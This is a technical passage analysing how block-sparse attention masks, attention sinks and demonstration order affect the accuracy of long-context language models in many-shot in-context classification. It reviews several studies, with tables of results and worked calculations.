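The table also shows how the mask separates *k* from *b*. Going from 500 to 3,000 demonstrations gives the test query six times as many and multiplies the full-attention average by six, but it raises the masked average by only 17%. Cutting the block size from 50 to 10 in a prompt of 500 demonstrations lowers the masked average from 144.5 to 33.3 without changing which demonstrations the test query gets.

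The mask removes only direct links, so information can still reach distant blocks through intermediate ones. It also removes no links from the first three blocks, so the first 150 demonstrations have the same stored vectors as under full attention. If those 150 would be enough for high accuracy by themselves, a good score under the mask is weak evidence about the remaining demonstrations.

### Five hundred banking messages

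On Banking-77, with Llama2-80k, 500 demonstrations and blocks of 50, full attention scored 80.04% and the mask 77.51%, a loss of 2.5 points. The masked prompt kept 97% of the accuracy with 58% of the direct links. Using only one local block keeps 44% of the links, by the same arithmetic as above, and lowered accuracy further, to 75.12%.

Testing at 500 demonstrations is a reasonable way to look for a loss, because the model was still gaining from new demonstrations at that point. Under full attention, it reached 88% accuracy with 1,750. If accuracy had levelled off well before 500, the mask could have made many of the later demonstrations useless without lowering the score much.

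The percentage of full accuracy retained can overstate how much of the benefit from extra demonstrations the mask keeps, however, because a short prompt already supplies part of that accuracy. The original Llama-2, whose window holds 100 Banking-77 demonstrations, scored 56.4%. If Llama2-80k would score about the same with 100 demonstrations, going to 500 adds 23.7 points under full attention and 21.2 under the mask. On that rough estimate, the mask keeps about 89% of the improvement.

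Bertsch and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures. On 250 test queries, 2.5 points is about six answers. The two averages may also cover different numbers of runs. An average over ten runs of 250 queries moves in steps of 0.04 points, so it can equal 80.04% but not 77.51%. Bertsch and colleagues also chose this mask because it did best of the five they tried on this dataset, which could make the loss look a little smaller than it is. Even with these problems, the true loss is unlikely to be large.

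The bigger weakness is that the mask tested here leaves more than half of the links in place, whereas the prediction was about a mask that severely restricts attention between distant demonstrations. A harder test would require smaller blocks or a longer prompt.

### Smaller blocks, and more of them

Bertsch and colleagues tried smaller blocks on Banking-77 with Llama2-32k, keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. Blocks of 50 demonstrations recovered about 95% of full-attention accuracy. With fewer than ten per block, accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the test query could still attend to every demonstration.

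The near-zero scores probably come from something the mask disrupts in the model, and not just from a shortage of context. Ordinary short prompts give their demonstrations even less context and still work. Bertsch and colleagues report that going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations adds at most 50.8 points, and Llama2-80k scores above 83% on Banking-77 with 750. With an ordinary prompt of ten, that model should therefore score at least 30% or so, even though each demonstration has on average only 4.5 others before it. By comparison, a late demonstration can attend to as many as 35 others with blocks of nine. Masks without a sink block or without local blocks also do badly, even with blocks of 50.

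In the second test, the block size stayed fixed while the number of blocks increased. The extra demonstrations helped only when each block had at least about ten.

The two tests together suggest that accuracy depends on more than the number of available demonstrations. Adding demonstrations helps only if the model encodes them well enough, which seems to require attention between each demonstration and some of its neighbours. Once blocks are large enough for this, the benefit of enlarging them further shrinks quickly. Going from blocks of 50 to full attention added only the last 5% of accuracy, although Llama2-32k can take in up to 838 Banking-77 demonstrations.

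### The same mask on five datasets

Xiao and colleagues reran the comparison on all five datasets, using Llama2-32k, blocks of 50, the same mask and about 30,000 tokens of demonstrations. The team was not independent, since three of the five authors also worked on the earlier paper.

The table below shows the share of remaining links, calculated from the formula above. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy Bertsch and colleagues report for the original Llama-2 with as many demonstrations as fit in its short context window.

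| Dataset | Demonstrations | Links that remain | Full attention | Masked | Original Llama-2 (demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 1,050 | 31% | 93% | 91% | 80.5% (140) |
| TREC-fine | 1,000 | 32% | 76% | 76% | 61.4% (131) |
| NLU | 1,150 | 28% | 86% | 82% | 76.9% (162) |
| Banking-77 | 800 | 39% | 81% | 80% | 56.4% (100) |
| Clinic-150 | 1,000 | 32% | 85% | 80% | 60.9% (145) |
| Average | | | 84% | 82% | 67.2% |

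Accuracy drops by about two points on average, much as in the earlier test, even though the mask removed roughly two thirds of the links this time rather than 42%. This is better evidence for the original prediction, and it makes it less likely that the good result on Banking-77 came from choosing the mask on that dataset.

Accuracy didn't fall on TREC-fine, but it fell by one point on Banking-77, four on NLU and five on Clinic-150. Clinic-150 has the most labels and the largest loss, but Banking-77 has more labels than NLU and a smaller loss, so the number of labels doesn't explain the pattern. Xiao and colleagues scored 250 test queries per dataset and averaged over ten runs. Their full-attention scores for NLU and Clinic-150 differ by a point between two of their tables, so one-point differences mean little.

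The last column matters because the mask does not affect the first 150 demonstrations. The ideal baseline would be Llama2-32k with full attention on those 150 alone. The original Llama-2 is an imperfect substitute because the extra training for long prompts changed the model's performance on short ones. With the original Llama-2 as the baseline, the masked prompts keep about 86% of the average improvement from adding demonstrations. The figure is close to 100% for TREC-fine and Banking-77, about 79% for Clinic-150 and a little over half for NLU.

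Another way to measure the loss is to find how many demonstrations would give the same accuracy under full attention. Bertsch and colleagues recorded the smallest number they tested that brought each model to 95% of its best accuracy. For Llama2-32k, this was 100 on TREC, 250 on TREC-fine, 500 on NLU and Banking-77, and 750 on Clinic-150. The masked scores are about 95% of the full-attention scores on NLU and about 94% on Clinic-150. Masking 1,000 demonstrations therefore lowered accuracy roughly as much as removing a quarter of them on Clinic-150, and possibly as much as removing half on NLU.

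TREC is the weakest test among the five datasets. If 100 demonstrations bring the model to 95% of its best accuracy, the first three blocks could produce most of the masked score of 91%, even if the other 900 demonstrations added little. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, the later blocks must have contributed a good deal.

### Three thousand demonstrations

Xiao and colleagues state that for prompts of 90,000 tokens, the mask is over 90% sparse and performance remains strong. Prompts of this length hold from 2,400 demonstrations (Banking-77) to 3,450 (NLU).

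On Banking-77, the mask removes 86% of the links that causal attention allows, and on NLU it removes 90%. Across the whole attention matrix, including the half that causal attention already blocks, 93% to 95% of cells are empty. The claim of more than 90% sparsity fits the second count. But full causal attention is already about 50% sparse by that count, so the first count better reflects what the mask changes.

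The accuracy claim at 90,000 tokens has less evidence behind it than the one at 30,000. Xiao and colleagues say that blocks of 50 cause minimal loss at both lengths, but they don't give scores for full and masked attention over the same 90,000 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, full attention over the whole pool averaged 91% and their complete method averaged 90%, with no dataset losing more than two points. But the complete method also selects 30% of the pool for each test query, so the query no longer attends to the same demonstrations. Selection alone could raise or lower accuracy, and a gain from it could hide some of the loss from the mask.

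A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Xiao and colleagues selected 10% of the pool, in whole blocks, and compared two ways of giving the model those demonstrations. The model either read them afresh with full attention or reused the vectors it had stored when it encoded the whole pool under the mask. With the 90,000-token pool, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89% with full attention and 88% with the stored vectors. With 30,000 tokens the scores were 84% and 82%, and Llama2-32k scored 79% both ways. The loss is small on the newer model, but the test query in this experiment attended to only a few hundred demonstrations, not thousands.

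One result from the same paper fits less well. In a test of block order with Llama-2 and the 30,000-token pool, accuracy with the blocks in their original order averaged 86.2% with fresh reading and 83.4% with the stored vectors. More than half of that gap came from TREC-fine, where accuracy fell from 84.5% to 75.9%, although it had not fallen when the test query could attend to the whole pool. If both versions used the same blocks, the accuracy lost to masking can vary by several points on one dataset, depending on which demonstrations the test query attends to.

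The mask also saves less computation than one might expect from the number of links it removes. For the 90,000-token pool, encoding under full attention took 6.5 times as long as building the search index that Xiao and colleagues use for selection, while encoding under the mask took about three times as long. Removing nearly nine tenths of the links cut encoding time by only about half because the model still does the rest of its computation for every token. Another practical advantage of the mask is that adding a block takes the same amount of computation however large the pool is, because the new block attends to only three others.

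### Did the masked prompts have more demonstrations?

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) objected in *Retrieval or Global Context Understanding?* that the comparison may be biased because "block attention allows access to more demonstrations". If they are right, the extra demonstrations could make up for the damage, which would explain why masking reduced accuracy so little.

The objection doesn't apply to the Banking-77 comparison. With full attention and with every mask, the test query could attend to all 500 demonstrations. Under the masks, demonstrations could attend to fewer of the others. Xiao and colleagues used the same design in their runs on whole pools.

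The objection does apply to the earlier experiments with parallel context windows, which compared three blocks with a single one. It would also apply if the two methods had to use the same amount of attention. The masked prompt of 500 demonstrations has 72,250 direct links between demonstrations, about as many as 380 demonstrations have under full attention. The masked prompt of 3,000 has as many as about 1,009 do. Masking therefore allows a longer prompt for the same number of links. That is a reason to use the mask, but it doesn't bias a comparison in which *k* is the same.

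Zou and colleagues make this objection in a single sentence and don't say which comparison they mean. They may have been responding to the first version of the paper by Bertsch and colleagues, from May 2024. The current version must be later, because it cites Star Attention, a method for processing long prompts faster that appeared in November 2024. The first version may have described the masks or the comparison in a way that made the objection more reasonable. Zou and colleagues also object that the experiment covers only classification, which is still true of the masking results here.

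### Newer and larger models

All the models in these comparisons have seven or eight billion parameters. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study in which another team repeated the fixed-*k* comparison with this mask on a larger or newer model. *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* (2025) describes the mask as "widely adopted in in-context learning" and cites Bertsch and colleagues for it, but it studies the efficiency of attention and does not test whether the accuracy results hold up.

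The closest thing to an outside check is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which also kept the demonstrations the same. They isolated the blocks completely and saw larger accuracy losses than the sink-and-local mask causes, especially with many small blocks. But the experiments also score answers differently, so comparing them can't show how much accuracy the mask's extra links preserve on that model.

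Repeating the test on a much stronger model would require choosing the task carefully. With ordinary Clinic-150 prompts, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early. On such a task, a mask could damage most of the prompt and still appear harmless, because the later demonstrations add little to accuracy even without a mask.

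## Why does accuracy collapse when each block sees only itself?

The mask that preserved most of the Banking-77 accuracy lets each block attend to a sink block and two local blocks. Bertsch and colleagues also tested masks that lack one or both of these parts, using Llama2-80k and the same 500 demonstrations in ten blocks of 50. The middle column below, calculated from the masks, gives the average number of other demonstrations that a demonstration can attend to directly.

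| Mask | Others within direct reach | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self only | 24.5 | 18.7% |
| One local block, no sink | 69.5 | 51.2% |
| Sink block, no local blocks | 69.5 | 62.2% |
| Sink and one local block | 109.5 | 75.1% |
| Sink and two local blocks | 144.5 | 77.5% |
| Full attention | 249.5 | 80.0% |

Accuracy drops to 18.7% when 500 demonstrations are split into blocks and each block attends only to itself. The original Llama-2 scored 56.4% with an ordinary prompt of only 100 demonstrations from the same dataset.

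The local-only mask scored 11 points lower than the sink-only mask, a difference of about 27 answers out of 250, even though it gives each demonstration access to at least as much context. Under both masks, every block after the first attends directly to one other block. Under the local-only mask, block 10 can receive information from every earlier block through a chain of up to nine steps, while under the sink-only mask it can receive information only from block 1. On this dataset, at least, access to the first block seems to matter for some reason other than the amount of information in it.

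Xiao and colleagues ran two of these masks on all five datasets with Llama2-32k, again with 50 demonstrations per block but 30,000 tokens of demonstrations. Accuracy was much lower.

| Dataset | Blocks | Full attention | Sink + self | Self only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-77 | 16 | 81 | 34 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Clinic-150 | 20 | 85 | 33 | 2 | 0.7 |
| NLU | 23 | 86 | 27 | 6 | 1.5 |
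| TREC | 21 | 93 | 24 | 21 | 16.7 |
| TREC-fine | 20 | 76 | 17 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Average | | 84 | 27 | 9 | 4.4 |

With isolated blocks, the model barely beats chance on Banking-77 and Clinic-150. It scores 15% on TREC-fine, where guessing evenly among the 50 labels would give 2%. But some of those labels are much more common than others, so a model could score well above 2% by repeating a common one. Adding the sink block raises accuracy by 21 to 32 points on the three intent datasets but by only 2 or 3 on the two question datasets. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

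### Why the sink block alone did better in one study

On Banking-77, the mask with a sink block and no local blocks scored 62% in one study and 34% in the other, although full attention scored about 80% in both. The amount of context can't explain the difference between the studies, because a demonstration could attend to an average of 69.5 others in the first and 71.4 in the second.

The studies differ in the number of blocks, ten against sixteen, and in the model. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of blocks and conclude that this mask works well only with fewer than four. That is partly true by construction, because with two blocks the mask removes nothing, and with three it only stops block 3 from attending to block 2. But it doesn't follow that going from ten blocks to sixteen would lower accuracy by 28 points. The two versions of Llama-2 also had different further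 training, and the mask may reduce accuracy more in one than in the other. Running Llama2-80k with sixteen blocks would separate the two possibilities.

A third set of results suggests that the model and setup can strongly affect how much isolation lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with sixteen isolated blocks of 1,000 tokens and averaged 46.4% over the same five datasets, compared with 72.2% for full attention. Xiao and colleagues used about as many isolated blocks, each somewhat longer, but averaged 9%, compared with 84% for full attention. They also used constrained decoding, which should have raised their accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues let the model answer freely. Apart from the newer model, the main difference is that Zhang and colleagues restart the position count in every block, which puts all blocks close to the test query. Neither team tried both position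 schemes on one model, so it is unclear which change made isolation so much less harmful.

### Missing information or unfamiliar attention

Accuracy may collapse because demonstrations need information from one another. Bertsch and colleagues favour this explanation for very small blocks, where they suspect that "inadequate contextualization" makes the stored vectors less informative.

The other explanation is that the mask produces attention patterns that never occurred in training. The stored vectors might contain all the information needed to answer the test query, but in a form or combination that the model can't use properly.

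The collapse is hard to explain by missing information alone, because demonstrations in ordinary short prompts have just as little context and those prompts still work. Bertsch and colleagues found that, with fewer than ten demonstrations per block, attending to many blocks gave lower accuracy than attending to just one. Extra demonstrations that the model encodes at least as well as those in the single block should not lower accuracy, so something goes wrong when the model combines the blocks.

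Missing information may still be a partial cause. Accuracy rises from 62% to 75% when each block can also attend to the block before it, which fits both explanations. The previous block supplies more demonstrations to compare, and it also gives the current block a passage directly before it, as in ordinary text.

### Evidence from smaller groups

Experiments on block size have the same ambiguity. In structured prompting, Hao and colleagues divided a fixed number of demonstrations into shorter, more numerous groups. Accuracy generally fell as the groups got shorter, with a large drop for their 1.3-billion-parameter model when each group filled only a quarter of the context window, or about 512 tokens. Shorter groups give each demonstration less context, but they also mean the model has to combine more separately encoded groups when it processes the test query, so both explanations predict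 the drop.

In the same paper, Hao and colleagues report on groups of a single demonstration, which would have the practical advantage that the order of the demonstrations could no longer affect the answer. They state that such groups worked well in the 1.3-billion-parameter model but not in the 13-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models benefit more from the information each demonstration gets from earlier ones.

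This is hard to reconcile with the large drop in the smaller model. A single demonstration is usually far shorter than a quarter of a context window, so a model that performs poorly with quarter-window groups should do at least as poorly with single demonstrations. Hao and colleagues give no scores for the single-demonstration runs and don't name the datasets. The runs may have used easier tasks or fewer demonstrations, or "works well" may mean only that accuracy was better than with no demonstrations. These results therefore give little support to the idea that larger models depend more on context between demonstrations.

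### How attention sinks form

Attention sinks probably explain why the first block is important. The paper on StreamingLLM, a method for running models over very long texts, identified these as tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. A sink forms and then multiplies roughly as follows.

1. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere.
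2. Trained models often put it on the first token or first few tokens of the text, which every later token can attend to.
3. The causal mask leaves the very first token with nothing to attend to but itself, and the model computes an unusual key for it. Zhang and colleagues found that this key is much shorter than other keys. Yang, Chen and Chen found that it also points in a different direction, and that query vectors have unusually high scores with it.
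4. In an isolated block, the first token also has nothing before it. The model therefore treats it much like the start of a text. Zhang and colleagues measured the same very short keys at the start of every block.
5. The test query attends to all the blocks at once, so it meets as many sinks as there are blocks. A text in training has sinks only at its beginning.

A made-up example shows how this could harm accuracy. Suppose a head in the test query gives a sink a score of 5, a relevant demonstration token a score of 4, and each of 100 irrelevant tokens a score of 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 1. With one sink, the relevant token gets 54.6/303 of the weight, or 18%. With ten such sinks, it gets 54.6/1,639, or 3.3%, which is less than a fifth as much even though its score is the same.

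Sinks can also explain why both reduced masks in the first table do better than isolation. If every block can attend to the first block, every later block has tokens before it, and all blocks share one set of sinks. Under the local-only mask, every later block also has tokens before it, but from the third block on, it can't attend to the start of the prompt, where heads normally put their unneeded weight. This would fit the local-only mask's lower accuracy, although Bertsch and colleagues didn't measure sinks under either mask.

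Extra sinks may also be why parallel context windows did worse when every block had its own start-of-text marker, though Ratner and colleagues didn't test this.

Reused positions aren't necessary for the collapse, because Bertsch and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both observed it with ordinary positions. They may still contribute to it. If every block starts at position 1, its first token has the position number that the model associates with the start of a text, which may cause the model to form a sink there. This hypothesis is most plausible for models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2. With rotary embeddings, position affects attention only through the distance between tokens, so restarting the count changes nothing inside an isolated block and affects only how far the block appears to be from the test query.

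Having several attention sinks doesn't always make accuracy collapse. Yang, Chen and Chen compared the keys of first tokens across different texts and found them nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They then rotated these keys in Llama-3-8B while it answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. Rotation didn't change accuracy under full attention, but when the documents were encoded separately, accuracy fell once the rotation exceeded 150 degrees, or from 90 degrees if each document's key was rotated about a different axis. Separate blocks thus seem to work together partly because their first tokens have such similar keys.

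### Scattered attention

Zhang and colleagues looked for a measurable sign that attention had gone wrong and settled on entropy. For attention weights $w_j$, it is

$$H = -\sum_j w_j \log w_j$$

Attention entropy is zero if all the weight falls on one token, 1.4 if four tokens share it equally, and 4.6 if a hundred do. In Llama-3.1-8B, the final tokens of a text had much higher attention entropy when the model encoded the earlier text in four isolated blocks than when it used full attention. Across settings, entropy and performance at predicting the end of a text had a correlation of about 0.95.

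Zhang and colleagues trace the higher entropy to the key vectors. Under full attention, keys tend to get longer as a text goes on. Each isolated block starts again from the beginning, so its keys stay shorter. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so shorter keys bring the scores closer to zero, and the softmax then spreads the weight more evenly. Why keys get longer as a text goes on remains an open question.

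A correlation of 0.95 doesn't show that scattered attention causes the errors, since using more blocks could independently raise entropy and remove useful information. Tasks with unrelated entries provide better evidence. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to find a fact hidden in a long context, or the value that belongs to a key in a long list. The right value for a key doesn't depend on any other entry, so the model can read the entries separately without losing information it needs. With 8,000 tokens, accuracy still fell from 99.5% under full attention to 81.6% with four blocks, 41.0% with eight and 2.2% with sixteen. On the classification datasets, accuracy was 66.0% under full attention and 34.0% with sixteen blocks. Exact recall is a strict test, but the result shows that isolating blocks can destroy accuracy without removing any information the task requires.

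### Repairs that leave the blocks isolated

Restoring accuracy while the blocks remain isolated gives more direct evidence, because the demonstrations still can't exchange information. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to do this on Llama-3.1-8B. The first puts a short shared prefix before all the blocks. Every block can attend to the prefix, so it becomes the attention sink and the blocks don't form their own. Their prefix was a one-line instruction to answer the question from the given contexts. Preliminary runs suggested that its wording hardly mattered, and even line breaks worked.

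The other repair, selective attention, acts only on the test query. It scores each block by adding up the five largest attention weights on its tokens, keeps the blocks with the highest scores, and removes the rest. It then scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to one. By default, it selects blocks separately in each layer, and all heads and all tokens of the test query in that layer share the selection.

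The most detailed test of selective attention measured average accuracy on the five classification datasets in a hard case, with 8,000 tokens of demonstrations split into 64 blocks of about five demonstrations each.

| Blocks that each layer keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 64, no selection | 10.8% |
| 10 | 28.6% |
| 5 | 36.0% |
| 2 | 33.0% |
| 1 | 26.0% |
| Full attention, undivided prompt | 66.0% |

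Letting the test query see only five blocks in each layer more than tripled accuracy. This gave the demonstrations no extra context, and the query lost access to most of them. A large part of the collapse must therefore come from how the query divides its attention, not from poor encoding of the demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues forced all layers to use the same selection of blocks, accuracy was only 22.4%, so the layers seem to draw on different blocks.

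Selection recovered 25 of the 55 points lost to isolation. Zhang and colleagues report that the shared prefix helped more than selecting two blocks did on the classification tasks, and that using both worked well overall. Even together, the two repairs didn't fully close the gap with full attention in their experiments. The remaining loss could come from missing information or from disturbances that these repairs don't correct.

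In another test, Zhang and colleagues took the keys from a run with full attention and the values from isolated blocks. The test query could then match demonstrations as it normally does, but the values it received had been encoded in isolation. If bad matching were the only problem, this should have beaten the repairs easily, but on classification it didn't consistently do so. Isolated encoding must therefore have degraded the values themselves, either because they lacked information from other demonstrations or because the mask had distorted them. Of the study's results, this one leaves the most room for missing information as a cause.

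APE, the method of Yang, Chen and Chen, also uses a shared prefix. It sharpens the test query's attention because models give high scores to tokens just before the current one. When several blocks all end next to the test query, that extra attention spreads over the endings of all the blocks. With a temperature *T* below one for the sharpening and a power *S* below one for the scaling factor, the weights are:

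$$Z = \sum_{j \in \text{demos}} e^{s_j/T}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}\, Z^{S-1}}{Z_p + Z^S + Z_x} \quad \text{for a demonstration token } j$$

Here $Z_p$ and $Z_x$ are the ordinary sums of exponentials for the prefix and for the test query's own tokens.

In the earlier example of five blocks, each with two tokens scoring 1 and 0, the better match gets 73% of its block's weight, and the total over the five blocks is 18.6. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores, which raises that share to 88% but also raises the total to 41.9. Setting *S* = 0.8 brings the total back down to 19.9, so the demonstrations as a whole get about as much attention as before, with more of it on the better matches.

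Yang, Chen and Chen added the three changes one at a time and averaged the results over four instruction-tuned models, Mistral with seven billion parameters and three others with eight or nine billion. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

| Method | GSM8K, 8 demonstrations | TriviaQA, 5 | MMLU, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
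| Isolated encoding | 38.3% | 68.0% | 63.1% |
| With shared prefix | 50.4% | 70.8% | 63.7% |
| With prefix and temperature | 51.2% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| With all three changes | 53.6% | 72.6% | 66.6% |

On GSM8K, the prefix accounts for 12.2 of the 15.4 points gained. The prefix is the existing instructions or, if there are none, a few line breaks, so it contains nothing from the other demonstrations. Instructions could help by describing the task, but line breaks also work, so extra attention sinks probably cause much of the accuracy loss.

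With all three changes, APE kept about 93% of full-attention accuracy on these tasks, with the largest remaining gap on GSM8K. These prompts had at most eight demonstrations, a far milder condition than the sixteen or more blocks Xiao and colleagues used. Yang, Chen and Chen also warn that the method is sensitive to the choice of *S* and *T*. None of these studies applied a shared prefix to the self-only mask on Llama2-32k, where accuracy had fallen to 9%. That experiment would show how much of the worst collapse comes from sinks, because a prefix of a few tokens would leave the demonstrations just as isolated.

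### Models that learn to read demonstrations apart

Training is another way to distinguish between the two explanations. If a model can learn to work with isolated demonstrations, the task doesn't require information to pass between them.

In *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained three versions of T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model. Its encoder reads the prompt, and its decoder attends to the encoder's output and produces text. One version used full attention in the encoder. Another, Fusion-in-Decoder, which came from earlier work on answering questions from documents, encoded each demonstration separately and joined the results for the decoder.

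The third version was their own design, SAICL, which blocks direct attention between demonstrations but still lets information pass between them through the test part of the prompt. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so each demonstration and the test part can attend to each other. Information can move from one demonstration to the test part in one layer and on to another demonstration in the next. Of the two altered models, only Fusion-in-Decoder encodes demonstrations without any exchange between them.

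Cai and colleagues drew on 142 tasks. They trained the models on prompts made of demonstrations and a test example, then tested them on tasks left out of training. The seven test settings differ in the types of task used for training and testing. The models scored how well the test text fitted each candidate label. Fusion-in-Decoder encoded each demonstration separately, along with the candidate label, so the encoding of a demonstration could include information from that label but not from the other demonstrations.

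The table gives the scores for two of the seven settings and the average over all seven, calculated from the published scores. The scores combine accuracy with macro-F1, which counts all labels equally.

| Demonstrations | Encoder | Average of seven settings | Trained and tested on classification | Trained on other tasks, tested on classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Full attention | 49.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
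| 16 | SAICL | 48.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 16 | Fusion-in-Decoder | 48.5 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| 64 | Full attention | 51.9 | 57.2 | 58.9 |
| 64 | SAICL | 51.8 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| 64 | Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 57.6 | 48.6 |

On average, the model that reads each of 64 demonstrations in its own block, the most severe form of isolation, comes within a point of full attention's accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had seen accuracy fall close to chance with 16 to 23 much larger blocks, but their model had not been trained the same way. For most of the tasks in this study, then, demonstrations don't need to exchange information while the model encodes them. The decoder can combine what it needs afterwards.

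This shows that a model can solve these tasks without contextualisation between demonstrations, so the tasks themselves do not need it. But a model trained only with full attention may have learned to use information from neighbouring demonstrations as it reads each one, and may lose accuracy when a mask removes that information. Habit in this sense includes both attention sinks and any useful work that the model has learned to do while reading the demonstrations but could have learned to do later.

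The last column of the table shows that the loss from isolation also depends on the model's training. With 64 demonstrations, isolation lowered the classification score by 10.3 points when the model had trained only on other kinds of task. SAICL, which lets some information pass between demonstrations, lowered it by 5.6. The loss disappeared when training included classification tasks. Cai and colleagues suggest that classification depends on knowing the label set and the format, which a model can infer by comparing demonstrations. A model already trained on classification may need this comparison less. In a separate test with up to hundreds of demonstrations, SAICL also improved more than Fusion-in-Decoder, which suggests that some exchange between demonstrations is useful.

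Other attempts at training have had mixed results. Yang, Chen and Chen tested CEPED, a version of Llama-2 with an added encoder that reads pieces of context separately. Even with many demonstrations, it only matched an ordinary one-demonstration prompt on TriviaQA, and it did worse than that prompt on GSM8K and MMLU. They suspect the cause is its training, which used unlabelled text and no instruction examples. Block-Attention and TurboRAG recover accuracy by fine-tuning the model for separate encoding, but they are meant for answering questions from retrieved documents. Xiao and colleagues think these systems needed fine-tuning because their masks have no local blocks. The ablations fit that idea, since adding two local blocks to the sink-and-self mask raised average accuracy from 27% to 82% without training.

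## What do examples gain from the examples near them?

With 50 demonstrations per block, the two local blocks that raise accuracy so much let a demonstration attend directly to up to a hundred more. Information from much earlier demonstrations also reaches it indirectly, because the neighbouring blocks have attended to their own neighbours.

### How far information can travel

With two local blocks, information can move up to two blocks further in each layer. In a 16-block prompt, like the Banking-77 prompts of Xiao and colleagues, it can therefore get from block 1 to block 16 in eight layers, even without the sink block. Llama2-32k has 32 layers, like Llama-2-7B, so this takes only a quarter of its layers.

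With *r* local blocks, the number of layers that information needs to get from block *h* to a later block *g* is at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{g-h}{r} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The sink block shortens this only for information from block 1, which can reach every other block in a single layer.

Only very long prompts exceed this reach. The 90,000-token NLU prompt has 69 blocks, and Llama-3.1-8B also has 32 layers. The keys and values in its last layer reflect 31 earlier rounds of attention, so information can cross at most 62 blocks. Block 69 can therefore receive information from every earlier block except blocks 2 to 6.

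The model doesn't necessarily use every possible path. At every step, it has to attend to the information, which then has to survive being mixed with everything else. If each step passed on a tenth of a signal, only a hundred-millionth would remain after eight steps. This figure is only illustrative, because many chains run in parallel and a model can amplify weak signals. The layer where information arrives also matters. Bakalova and colleagues found that demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B exchange information mostly in the lower half of the layers. If the Llama models work similarly, information that arrives near the top comes too late to be of much use.

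One of their experiments gives some idea of whether a chain can replace direct links. The task was to capitalise a word, as in "mousse" and "Mousse", and each prompt had ten demonstrations. In one version, each output could draw on all earlier outputs. In the other, it could draw only on the output just before it, so anything from further back had to come through the chain. Switching from all the links to the chain lowered accuracy from 97% to 94% in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2, from 97% to 82% in the nine-billion version, and from 90% to 68% in the 27-billion version. The chain did much worse than the direct links in the larger models, even though a chain through ten demonstrations needs far fewer steps than these models have layers. Some of the loss may come from the method, which adds noise by replacing the information on a blocked link with activations from random words.

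The mask of a sink block and two local blocks therefore limits direct attention without isolating the blocks. The models perform well without most direct long-range links, but a demonstration might still benefit from distant demonstrations through its neighbours. Encoding each block in a separate run, with only the sink block and its two neighbours in the prompt, would test this by removing the indirect links and keeping the direct ones. Neither Xiao's team nor Bertsch and colleagues report such a run.

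### Neighbours with different labels

A demonstration could benefit from its neighbours in several ways. They could make the contrast between labels clearer, such as between a faulty card and an inactive one. They also show the format of the inputs and outputs and which labels exist. Finally, they may affect how the model interprets an ambiguous demonstration or how much weight the model gives it. For example, "The shop's terminal turned my card down" could be about a declined payment or a faulty card.

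Bertsch and colleagues argue for contrast from an experiment with full attention. They grouped the demonstrations by label, which changes each demonstration's neighbours but removes no attention links. With few demonstrations this made little difference, because most labels appeared only once or twice. With 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, it lowered the accuracy of Llama2-32k by 25.7 percentage points, from 84.4% in random order to about 59%. This is slightly below the original Llama-2's accuracy with 145 demonstrations.

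The block mask lowered the same model's score on this dataset by only five points, although it removed two thirds of the direct links. This suggests that which demonstrations are nearby matters more than how many each one can attend to. If the 151 labels were equally common, each would have about eight demonstrations. The ten demonstrations before any given one would then have nearly ten different labels in random order, but only two or three in sorted order. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that demonstrations need context from others with different labels, and that models provide it effectively only over short distances.

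But sorting could also do harm for reasons unrelated to how the model encodes demonstrations. In the sorted prompt, nearly nine out of ten demonstrations have the same label as the one before, so a model that continues patterns may repeat the last label. Sorting also groups each intent's demonstrations together, and for many test queries the group with the correct intent is far from the end of the prompt. In random order, an intent with eight demonstrations usually has at least one fairly near the end. The team published its models' predictions, so anyone could check whether the wrong answers tend to repeat the last label or mostly occur on queries whose intent appears early in the prompt.

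Random reordering gives every demonstration new neighbours but keeps the labels mixed. In the same study, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. The model therefore doesn't seem to depend much on particular neighbours in long prompts. This makes it more likely that a general mix of neighbours is enough.

Xiao and colleagues grouped demonstrations with similar wording into the same block, using BM25, a standard search score based on shared words. In a third version, they then swapped 10% of the demonstrations between groups. The accuracies, in per cent, are for their complete method, in which the test query attends only to the most relevant blocks.

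| Dataset | Random blocks | Similar demonstrations together | Similar, with 10% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-77 | 82.0 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| NLU | 84.0 | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| TREC | 91.2 | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| TREC-fine | 76.6 | 69.2 | 76.4 |

The published average falls from 82.7% with random blocks to 76.4% with blocks of similar examples, though the five scores for the similar blocks average 77.6%. The losses on Banking-77, NLU and TREC-fine are statistically significant. Xiao and colleagues suggest that random blocks do well because they are diverse.

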